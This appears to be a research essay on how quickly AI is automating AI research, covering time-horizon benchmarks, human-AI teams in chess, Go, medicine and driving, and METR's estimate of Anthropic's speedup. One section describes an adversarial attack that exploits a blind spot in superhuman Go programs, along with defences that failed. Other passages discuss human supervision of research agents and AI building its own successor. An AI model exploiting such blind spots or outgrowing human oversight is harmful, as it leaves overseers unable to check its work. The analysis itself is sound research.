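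Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' data to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He calculated that the 80% horizon on real work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on benchmark scores and METR's trend were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

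If this is right, the gap between tidy tests and real research is widening. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that AI fails for reasons other than length, and Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible. If 15% of tasks were impossible, or so badly described that nobody could do them, AI would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a curve like GPT-5's, that would reduce the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than five, even though the model is no worse.

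The 50% figures look less alarming. If OpenAI's agents complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50% horizon is probably two or three hours, more than ten times the 80% horizon. Greenblatt estimated in March that 50% horizons on random tasks at AI companies were only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and he saw no sign that this gap was growing quickly. Naam's data are good evidence that unsupervised AI is unreliable on real work, but weaker evidence that real research ability has stopped keeping up with test performance, particularly since they cover only a few months and exclude Anthropic.

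### What happened to earlier weak spots

Research-level mathematics was a clear weak spot for AI models in November 2024, but the gap closed in 22 months. Leading models at first solved less than 2% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's newly released set of very hard problems with checkable answers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the benchmark's most difficult tier.

Models took less time to improve at unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People find them fairly easy, but leading models scored close to zero when the ARC Prize Foundation previewed the test in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Erdil and Cotra discussed a similar video-game experiment in 2023, but they wanted to withhold a whole type of game from training, whereas developers can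 train on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3.

AI agents can do only some of the tasks people do on a computer. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher asked agents to move an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site, which takes a person about two hours if they also post it on the organisation's own website. Claude struggled to copy and paste the text. ChatGPT's browser moved the main text but made up the footnotes. By September, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's previous model had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. AI was improving quickly, but the newer model still failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

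Judgement in research remains the least resolved weakness. Erdil predicted it in 2023, and it still showed in 2026 in METR's update and in the trial by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues. But the P-Zero results suggest that part of the gap has closed, at least on questions with checkable answers.

The weaknesses that developers have fixed all had clear scores, which helped guide the work and also showed that it had succeeded. A weakness with no test has no score to report, so a list of past successes gives too much weight to the kinds of task that AI learns fastest.

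A perfect score can also hide a weakness. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many jobs, but its wider economic effects were still small when an Epoch AI researcher discussed the result. The researcher also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to analyse a set of forecasts and write an article about them, which is close to ordinary research work. After two rounds of feedback with around 40 comments, the researcher would still have preferred to start again. The article had many small faults in its facts, charts and explanations, and no single breakthrough would obviously fix them all.

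### How long the weak spots could extend the tail

For a task on which AI is behind, the delay depends on the size of the gap and how fast AI improves at that task:

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

The gap here is the ratio of the leading ability's horizon to the weaker ability's horizon. The delay is how long the weaker ability takes to reach the leading ability's current level.

| Pace of improvement on the weaker task | 20-fold gap | 100-fold gap |
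|---|---|---|
| Same as the leading task, doubling every 4 months | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Half as fast | 2.9 years | 4.4 years |
| A third as fast | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |
| No improvement | never | never |

In the first row, AI's worst abilities rise along with its best. The profile stays just as uneven, but any particular task remains a weak spot for only a couple of years. That would produce a gradual but short handover, and faster research would shorten it further. Mathematics and unfamiliar games fit this row or did even better.

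Judgement may belong in the second or third row. Greenblatt thinks it transfers poorly between fields, so outside heavily trained areas it improves mainly through pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. He guessed that pretraining was advancing at a half to a third of the pace of AI as a whole, although he thought 2026 might be an unusually fast year. At that rate, AI's judgement could keep improving while falling further behind its coding ability. Companies would then see fast progress overall while people kept doing the same few tasks for years.

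In the last row's scenario, some tasks would never be automated. AI research shows few signs of this, as AI has improved at nearly every task there that anyone has measured repeatedly. But unusual flaws can persist even in a system that is superhuman overall, as amateurs showed when they beat top Go programs.

Weak spots can also change. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 used too little computing power and often skipped large parts of a task. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, tended to use too much. Fixing one problem can reveal another that nobody had noticed. Epoch AI's researcher expects that once AI can prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part will be asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

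Suppose each weak spot takes 14 months to close, as ARC-AGI-3 did. Closing five would take 14 months if developers can see them all today and work on them at once. It would take almost six years if each becomes visible only after the previous one has closed, even though AI never stays bad at any one task for long.

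## How long people stayed useful in chess, Go and other fields

In a few fields, AI has already gone from helping people to doing better without them. The histories of these fields give some idea of how long people stay useful once AI does most of the work. Some writers on AI divide these histories into a human period, a "cyborg period" and an AI period. In the cyborg period, or complementarity period, a person working with AI does better than either would alone. It starts when the best people do better with AI than without it, and ends when spending the same money on more AI would help at least as much as adding a person. That end point is close to what Cotra calls supremacy.

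A person can avoid making an AI's work worse by always accepting its answers, but to improve the work they have to know when to overrule it. Suppose a chess program makes one bad move in 1,000. A player who overrules it ten times and catches the bad move has also replaced nine good ones. Even a player who overrules it only once, and correctly, may cost more than a faster computer that would have avoided the mistake.

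### Chess from Deep Blue to the freestyle tournaments

In chess, this period began in about 1997. Jon Edwards, a former world champion at correspondence chess, in which players can take days over a move, recalls that the engines on sale in 1996 were still too weak to affect play much (Edwards, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*). In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) notes that one match doesn't prove Deep Blue was the stronger player overall, and dates the first engine with a higher rating than any person to 2006. But an engine can help a player without being stronger than them, and from 1998 some of the world's best players competed with computer assistance in León, Spain.

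The best evidence that people could still help a stronger engine comes from the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments, eight online events held between 2005 and 2008. Entrants could use any engines, databases or human advisers. In the first event, two Hydra machines with 16 and 32 processors and special chess hardware failed to reach the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). After the quarter-finals, ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest player on the planet.

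Four days later, two amateurs won the tournament. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, used four engines on three ordinary computers. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his similarly strong colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 points to 1.5 (ChessBase, 2005, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*). Their win suggests that skill at running engines could matter more than skill at chess, though a four-game match is weak evidence.

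Engines playing alone did better in later events. In 2007 a 32-processor computer called Mission Control came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage (ChessBase, 2007, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). It came sixth in the final, which Vasik Rajlich won with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*). Rajlich had written the engine Rybka, so better software may have been part of his advantage. In the 2006 event, three copies of Rybka playing alone reached the tie-breaks, but Nickel reported that none got through.

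### Regan's comparison

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, used a much larger sample in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He compared 850 performances from the freestyle tournaments with 849 by engines in computer-only events from the same years. Each performance had to include at least 100 moves. A newer engine, Stockfish 4, analysed the games, and Regan ranked the performances in three ways:

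- how often the player chose the same move as Stockfish
- how much worse the player's moves were, on average, in Stockfish's judgement
- the same error, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player was, since players make larger errors in lopsided positions

The two groups were the same size, so freestyle entrants would have taken about half of the top places if neither group were better. When Regan ranked performances by agreement with Stockfish, freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two measures of error, they took slightly less than half of the top places.

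Regan traced the weaker results to one series of engine matches, which scored better than the other computer events on both measures of error. The engines in those matches also had more time per game than the freestyle entrants. But agreement with Stockfish may overstate how well the teams played, because a team that compares several engines will tend to choose moves that most engines rate highly, whether or not those moves are better.

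The study is therefore weaker evidence for the teams than some summaries imply. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that human-machine teams outperformed the best humans and the best machines in these tournaments. Teams did win most of the prizes, but Regan's figures show them clearly ahead on only one of three measures. Neither source compares teams and engines at equal cost.

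### Why the estimates run from ten to seventeen years

The freestyle tournaments stopped in 2008, before anyone had established that people no longer helped. The period from León in 1998 to the last tournament was ten years. The pseudonymous writer Gwern put it at "barely a decade" in a comment that avturchin reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (2018). Gwern thought it would have been shorter if researchers had kept working seriously on computer chess after Deep Blue.

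People stayed useful in chess for 17 years if the count runs from Deep Blue to 2014. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) supports that later end date, based on a discussion among freestyle players. The best freestyle teams were still ahead at 90 minutes per game around 2008, but may no longer have been by 2013 or 2014. According to the post, people had long been useless at 30 or 60 seconds a game but still helped in games with a day for each move.

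How long people stayed useful depended on how much time they had to think. With enough time, a player could notice where two engines disagreed and make both search deeper. As engines improved, players found it harder to find serious disagreements and to tell which engine to trust.

Correspondence chess players stayed useful longest. In 2017 Jon Edwards beat the reigning Russian champion with a move he had prepared before the game, which engines undervalued unless they searched deeply. He says this changed when engines based on neural networks arrived a few years later. After winning the 2020–2022 world championship, he still said that his long-term plans were "human inspired and directed" (Edwards, 2023, *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*).

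The results give little support to that claim. Edwards won two games and drew 14. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win came from an opponent's clerical error and the other from a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. The other 120 games in the final included one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win one of the games he drew. Paying someone for that many hours would cost as much as a lot of computing.

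In the next final, players drew 126 of 136 games, and all ten wins followed the sudden death of one competitor (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten people shared the title. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the following final, and every one was a draw (Tani, 2026). Organisers are now testing a scoring system that gives more points for some draws than others (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*).

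This puts the end of the period in correspondence chess at about 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue. But if both sides play almost perfectly, the game is drawn even if one person has slightly improved on the engine's moves. So the results show that people can hardly ever turn their contribution into a win, but they don't show that people contribute nothing.

### Go

People had much less time to help Go programs. In March 2016 AlphaGo, made by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. Lee won the fourth game, and DeepMind's head told reporters that the loss would help the company identify weaknesses in the program (Fortune, 2016). A strong player working with AlphaGo might have spotted some of the mistakes it made in that game.

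Gwern estimated that people could usefully assist Go programs for "a year at best". By the time an improved version of AlphaGo played the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, people seemed too far behind to help. AlphaGo Zero, announced later that year, beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none. However, Go had no equivalent of chess's freestyle tournaments, so the estimate rests on how far the programs had pulled ahead. That lead doesn't prove people couldn't help, because in chess, teams of people and engines were still winning tournaments after engines had overtaken people.

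People have since learned a good deal from Go programs. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, beat the program KataGo two games to one. But he had a two-stone head start and extra time. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he needed these advantages because people can no longer compete on even terms.

### The blind spot in Go programs

A Go program that was far stronger than people on average could still make mistakes that a beginner could avoid. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to exploit KataGo. It lost to amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and its training used less than 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

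The attacker gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a ring of its own stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring. The attack won less often when KataGo searched more positions, but it still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program without computer help while playing. *Human games* includes his win against a version of KataGo that searched 100,000 positions per move.

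Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. None withstood new attacks.

- KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training games. A new attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even with 65,536 positions searched per move. Another, which tricked an earlier version into giving away two stones, won 91% at a lower search setting.
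- The researchers trained a defender and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but a new one won 81% of games after using less than 5% as much computation as the defender.
- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer. It had the same weakness.

They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing copies of itself. If neither copy tries the trick, neither learns to defend against it.

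A beginner who knows about the ring could therefore still help KataGo against an opponent trying to exploit it, nearly ten years after people stopped helping against ordinary opponents. Similarly, a model that does research better than people on average might still make the same serious mistake whenever a rare situation comes up. The company would then have a reason to keep people to watch for that mistake, unless it could train a separate AI to catch it.

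### When teams beat the better partner

Freestyle players chose their engines and practised with them, which most people who use AI at work haven't done to the same extent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

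On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from one experiment show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
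| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people will often stop improving on what AI can do alone soon after it overtakes them at a task. They may have stayed useful longer in chess because freestyle players could compare several engines and knew the weaknesses of each.

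The experiments are only a partial guide to research. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, and only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of a task. Most research tasks are also closer to creating something than to choosing among fixed options, and teams did better on the creative kind. Their average gain on creative tasks was 0.19 standard deviations, but with only 34 results it could have been due to chance.

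### Diagnosis, driving and mathematics

In medical diagnosis, AI may have overtaken doctors before doctors learned to work well with it. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The AI was right in 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for doctors who could consult reference materials. In more typical emergency cases, the AI was right 80% of the time, compared with 47% for those doctors. These figures compare AI with doctors, so they don't show what a doctor could add to the AI.

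An older trial, reported by Goh and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did make that comparison. It gave 50 doctors written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. On this evidence, the doctors would have done better to accept GPT-4's answers. But for a written case, someone has already talked to the patient and decided what to record, so the result may not apply to diagnosis in a hospital.

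Driverless cars took far longer. In 1995 researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the way, while they worked the pedals. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix 25 years later. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, and Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

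Even then, some driving was not yet automated. On 11 November California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Self-driving cars can therefore be safer than people on average and still, like KataGo, handle an unusual situation badly.

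Driving supports the long-tail view better than any other case here, but its mistakes can be harder to reverse than most mistakes in AI research. A car has to handle a rare situation safely the first time, while a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. Developers can therefore hand many research tasks to AI while it still makes mistakes that would be unacceptable on a road.

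Mathematics is still in its complementarity period. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. They proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Terence Tao, in November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a great deal of help from AI, proved the same thing with no outside force. That result is stronger, so people working with AI were still doing mathematics at least as good as the best that AI had done largely on its own.

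It is also hard to say how much of the September proof came from AI alone. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Contributions are harder to separate in mathematics than in a game, where the record shows who played each move. A single early idea from a person may save the AI months of searching, or no time at all if the AI would have found it anyway.

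### How the periods compare

| Field | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, about 90 minutes a game | 1997–98 | 2008–14 | 10–17 years |
| Correspondence chess | About 1997 | About 2022 | About 25 years |
| Go, against ordinary opponents | 2016 | 2017 | A year at most |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Unclear | Perhaps by 2024 | Perhaps very short |
| Driving, from first long demonstration to public service without a driver | 1995 | 2020 in Phoenix, unfinished on freeways | At least 25 years |
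| Mathematical research | By 2026 | Not yet | Unknown |

The periods that began later look shorter, but this is weak evidence of a trend. The driving figure measures something different, because a car that steers itself most of the way doesn't necessarily make its driver any better. Chess and Go aren't independent, since the neural networks that changed correspondence chess built partly on methods from AlphaGo's successors. And a period that began recently can have a known length only if it was short, so the table can't yet show the length of any that will turn out to be long. If mathematicians stay useful until 2045, for example, the table will look quite different.

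People also tend to choose these examples after they know the outcome. Chess was a popular example of lasting teamwork between people and machines while the teams were winning, and became an example of how quickly people stop being useful after the teams stopped winning. When a commenter objected that one can't generalise from games to all human work, Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen had done so when the lesson was more comforting. That is a fair criticism of Kasparov and Cowen, but it doesn't answer the objection.

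Each game is a single task with a clear score, while AI research consists of many tasks, some of which are hard to score. Suppose research has 60 tasks, and each has a 5% chance of a complementarity period longer than ten years. If the periods are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one task will need people for more than ten years. If all 60 tasks depend on the same general ability and their periods end together, the chance is 5%. We can't tell from the history of one game which of these cases is closer to the truth.

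Chess may be a better guide to which kinds of research task people will stay useful on longest. People stopped helping first in games lasting a minute, then in games lasting an hour or two, and last in games with days for each move. By analogy, researchers should stay useful longest on slow decisions that commit a lot of resources, such as whether to spend three months and a large share of the company's computing power on one experiment. A few days of human thought would add little to the total time and resources used.

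That advantage would shrink as research sped up. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, the three-month experiment would take nine days, and a researcher who spent three days on the decision would delay it by a third of its length instead of a thirtieth. The researcher would choose experiments as well as before, but would have to improve the choice by ten times as much to justify the delay.

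## Which parts of AI research people still do

At the leading AI companies, people still choose most of the goals, decide which results to trust and supervise the agents that carry out the work. It is hard to say what share of the total work this is. Anthropic has published numbers on its use of AI, while OpenAI and Google have described theirs in general terms. Chan and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that practically every part of the company uses AI, and Google as saying that AI has some role in almost all coding, technical design and research ideas.

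### What Anthropic's two figures measure

The first figure is Claude's share of the new code merged into the company's codebase, which rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Lines count as Claude's even if an engineer spent hours describing and reviewing the change. In an October 2025 discussion, Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

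The second figure is the share of research and development work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes the same share as work that Claude "leads".

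The 26% figure is closer to the automated share, f, but it overstates how much work is done strictly without people, because someone still sets the task and is responsible for the result. It also leaves out everything Claude does under closer direction, so it understates how much Claude contributes.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment covered how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that was due to AI. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time, held about 15 interviews with employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, Brinsa (2026) notes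 in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times as fast.

The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain this, METR suggested that the main analysis may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its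 models to benchmarks less than others do. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more experiments. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

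METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, but Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that this finding covers only the next year. Outsiders can hardly check it because, as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and several intermediate measures. While people still direct most of the work, a task that takes 2% of their time would hardly show up as a bottleneck.

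Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

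### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, used its main result to estimate that AI must be speeding up each researcher by a factor of about ten. This is much more than two because researchers' labour is only one of the things that drive progress.

1. *From overall progress to software progress.* Effective compute grows through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If training runs are growing no faster than before, better algorithms have to provide all of the acceleration. Suppose each source normally contributes one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two to four then requires three units from algorithms, so software progress has to triple. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of the total, it has to go 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three, to allow for uncertainty about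 the size of the speedup and about AI's part in it.
2. *From software progress to labour.* Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of software progress depends on the square root of each. With computing power fixed, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. *Allowing for harder problems.* Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to contribute more each month just to keep up the new pace.

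Cotra didn't give a formula for the third step, but the threshold model's assumption that the workforce normally has to grow by 20% a year gives a rough idea of its size. After a year in which software makes two or three years' worth of progress, AI has to make up for one or two years of missing workforce growth. That raises the range of 4–9 times to roughly 5–13 times, which includes Cotra's guess of ten.

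She means that researchers work as if they had ten days for each day that passes, which is worth more than giving each of them nine assistants. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra found this surprisingly close to the calculated tenfold speedup. The calculation was rough, though, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, so the match shouldn't count for much.

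Estimates of the labour speedup needed to double the pace of AI progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about five times and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speedup it was then observing. Redwood Research interprets this as a speedup of about 40 times, which it considers far too high.

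| Source of estimate | Labour speedup needed to double progress | Smallest automated share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5× | 80% |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8× | 88% |
| Cotra | 10× | 90% |
| Anthropic | about 40× | 98% |

### Ninety percent or twenty-six

The last column is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure. A tenfold speedup would require automating at least 90% of the work, but in August Claude was leading only 26% of it, which limits the speedup to 1.35 times. With that speedup, and with progress split equally between algorithms and larger training runs, Cotra's first two steps imply that overall progress would be only about 8% faster than without AI.

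The dates may explain part of the gap. METR's conclusion is about October, and Claude's share was rising quickly. If that share followed an S-shaped curve from 1% in March through 26% in August, it would have been about 59% by October. The ceiling would then be 2.4, still far below ten.

AI also speeds up work that people still lead. In March, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Claude led 1% of the work at the time, so almost none of that gain could have come from work it led.

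Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, half of them spent coding, as Kwa assumes. Claude now leads 26 hours' worth of the coding and needs no human time for it. For a tenfold speedup, people would have to do the other 74 hours' worth of work in ten hours. If the remaining 24 hours' worth of coding took two hours, they would have eight left for 50 hours' worth of reading, discussion, planning and interpretation, which they would have to do more than six times as fast. AI can summarise papers and draft plans, so a good part of the saving is plausible, but a sixfold speedup is a lot for work that consists largely of thinking and talking to colleagues.

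Substitution between tasks raises the maximum overall speedup only modestly. With 26% of the work automated, an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 raises the maximum from 1.35 times to 1.8 times, if people can move freely to whatever AI can't do. A tenfold speedup through substitution alone would take an elasticity of about 0.87, well above most estimates. But the gain from substitution multiplies with the gain from AI speeding up the work people still lead. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would have to make that work about 5.5 times as fast to reach a tenfold speedup overall, instead of 7.4 times with no substitution.

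The third possibility is that researchers aren't ten times as fast. Cotra's calculation starts from how much faster progress is than before, and it magnifies any error in that figure. METR would not have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3. If progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same equal split gives a software speedup of 1.6 and a labour speedup of about 2.6. If progress is three times as fast, the labour speedup is 25.

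Staff estimates can't settle which parts of AI research people still do. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

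Even the low estimate, a 2.6-fold speedup, would require 61% automation under Amdahl's law, so an exaggerated speedup can't explain the gap by itself. Most likely, AI saves a great deal of time on work that people still lead, and the typical researcher's gain is also somewhat below tenfold. If so, the 26% figure would be a poor measure of how much AI is speeding up research today, but it may be a better guide to how much of the work would continue if the people left.

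### The tasks researchers expect to keep

Researchers have been fairly consistent about what AI will take over last. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their daily work. All of them expected automation over the following five years to focus on writing and debugging code. They thought the hardest tasks to automate were analysing results and high-level planning, such as finding new ideas and choosing a direction. They disagreed about planning experiments in detail, making large systems run efficiently and organising training across many chips.

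The order they predicted has held up better than the dates. The two most optimistic people thought that by 2029 agents would carry out experiments from a researcher's written description. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude could already match or outperform skilled people at this. One of the least optimistic people said 20–50% was an extremely optimistic upper bound on the productivity gain in their own work.

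*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports similar views from a larger set of interviews, held in August and September 2025. Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 11 worked or had worked at frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, from AI that is good at coding to AI that does research on its own. In the first stage, AI speeds up researchers, but human oversight limits the gain. In the second, AI handles parts of a project while people set the overall direction. In the third, AI runs complete research cycles. One professor expected companies to try to remove people from the process "by all means".

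Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample isn't representative. The interviews also took place before most of the progress described here.

Together with what Anthropic reported in 2026, these studies give a short list of tasks that people may keep longest:

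- choosing which problems are worth working on
- coming up with ideas that are new, rather than variations on old ones
- interpreting results and deciding which to trust
- recognising that an approach is a dead end
- supervising the AI systems that do everything else

Owen's interviewees said that high-level planning took relatively little time but was crucial to a project's success. If the first four tasks take 5% of researchers' time, Amdahl's law limits the speedup from automating everything else to 20 times, so research could become much faster while people still did all four.

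AI has started to do some of this work. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The improvement over those five months is more informative than the win rates themselves, which don't show that models have better judgement than researchers because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong.

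In another trial, Anthropic had a group of agents work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

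METR found that as of October, AI still couldn't make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", which suggested such contributions might come soon.

Jack Clark of Anthropic thinks the missing creativity may matter less than it seems. In *Automating AI Research*, he argues that most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are years apart. AI that was good only at this routine work could still improve itself, though more slowly than AI with new ideas. Clark thinks there is an over 60% chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without people by the end of 2028. His argument works best for the second task on the list. The routine work still requires judgement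 to choose what to enlarge and to decide whether a fix has worked.

Supervision is the one task that grows as AI does more of the work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six times as many hours as employees. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and managers who are hiring now look more for judgement and independence than for technical expertise.

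If agents' output doubles again and people keep reading the same fraction of it, non-technical staff will have no time for anything else. They will have to read a smaller fraction or leave more of the reading to AI. Anthropic has begun to leave more of its code review to AI. An automated reviewer now checks every proposed change, and the company calculated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its public website.

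### A standard list of tasks

Evidence about the remaining tasks is scattered because companies and studies each divide research differently. Epoch AI has tried to fix this with an inventory of more than sixty tasks. Forecasters mostly extend trends in computing power or in the length of tasks AI can complete, and Epoch AI worries that forecasters choose these measures because they are easy to track. With a shared list, forecasters could see which parts of research a rising benchmark score covers.

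The list has three levels. The "run" category, for example, contains monitoring training runs, keeping large groups of chips working, and keeping finished models available to users. Each of these is divided into specific tasks, such as noticing a problem during a training run. Companies could ask staff how much AI helps with each task, or sort their records of AI use by task, and publish the results in the same format.

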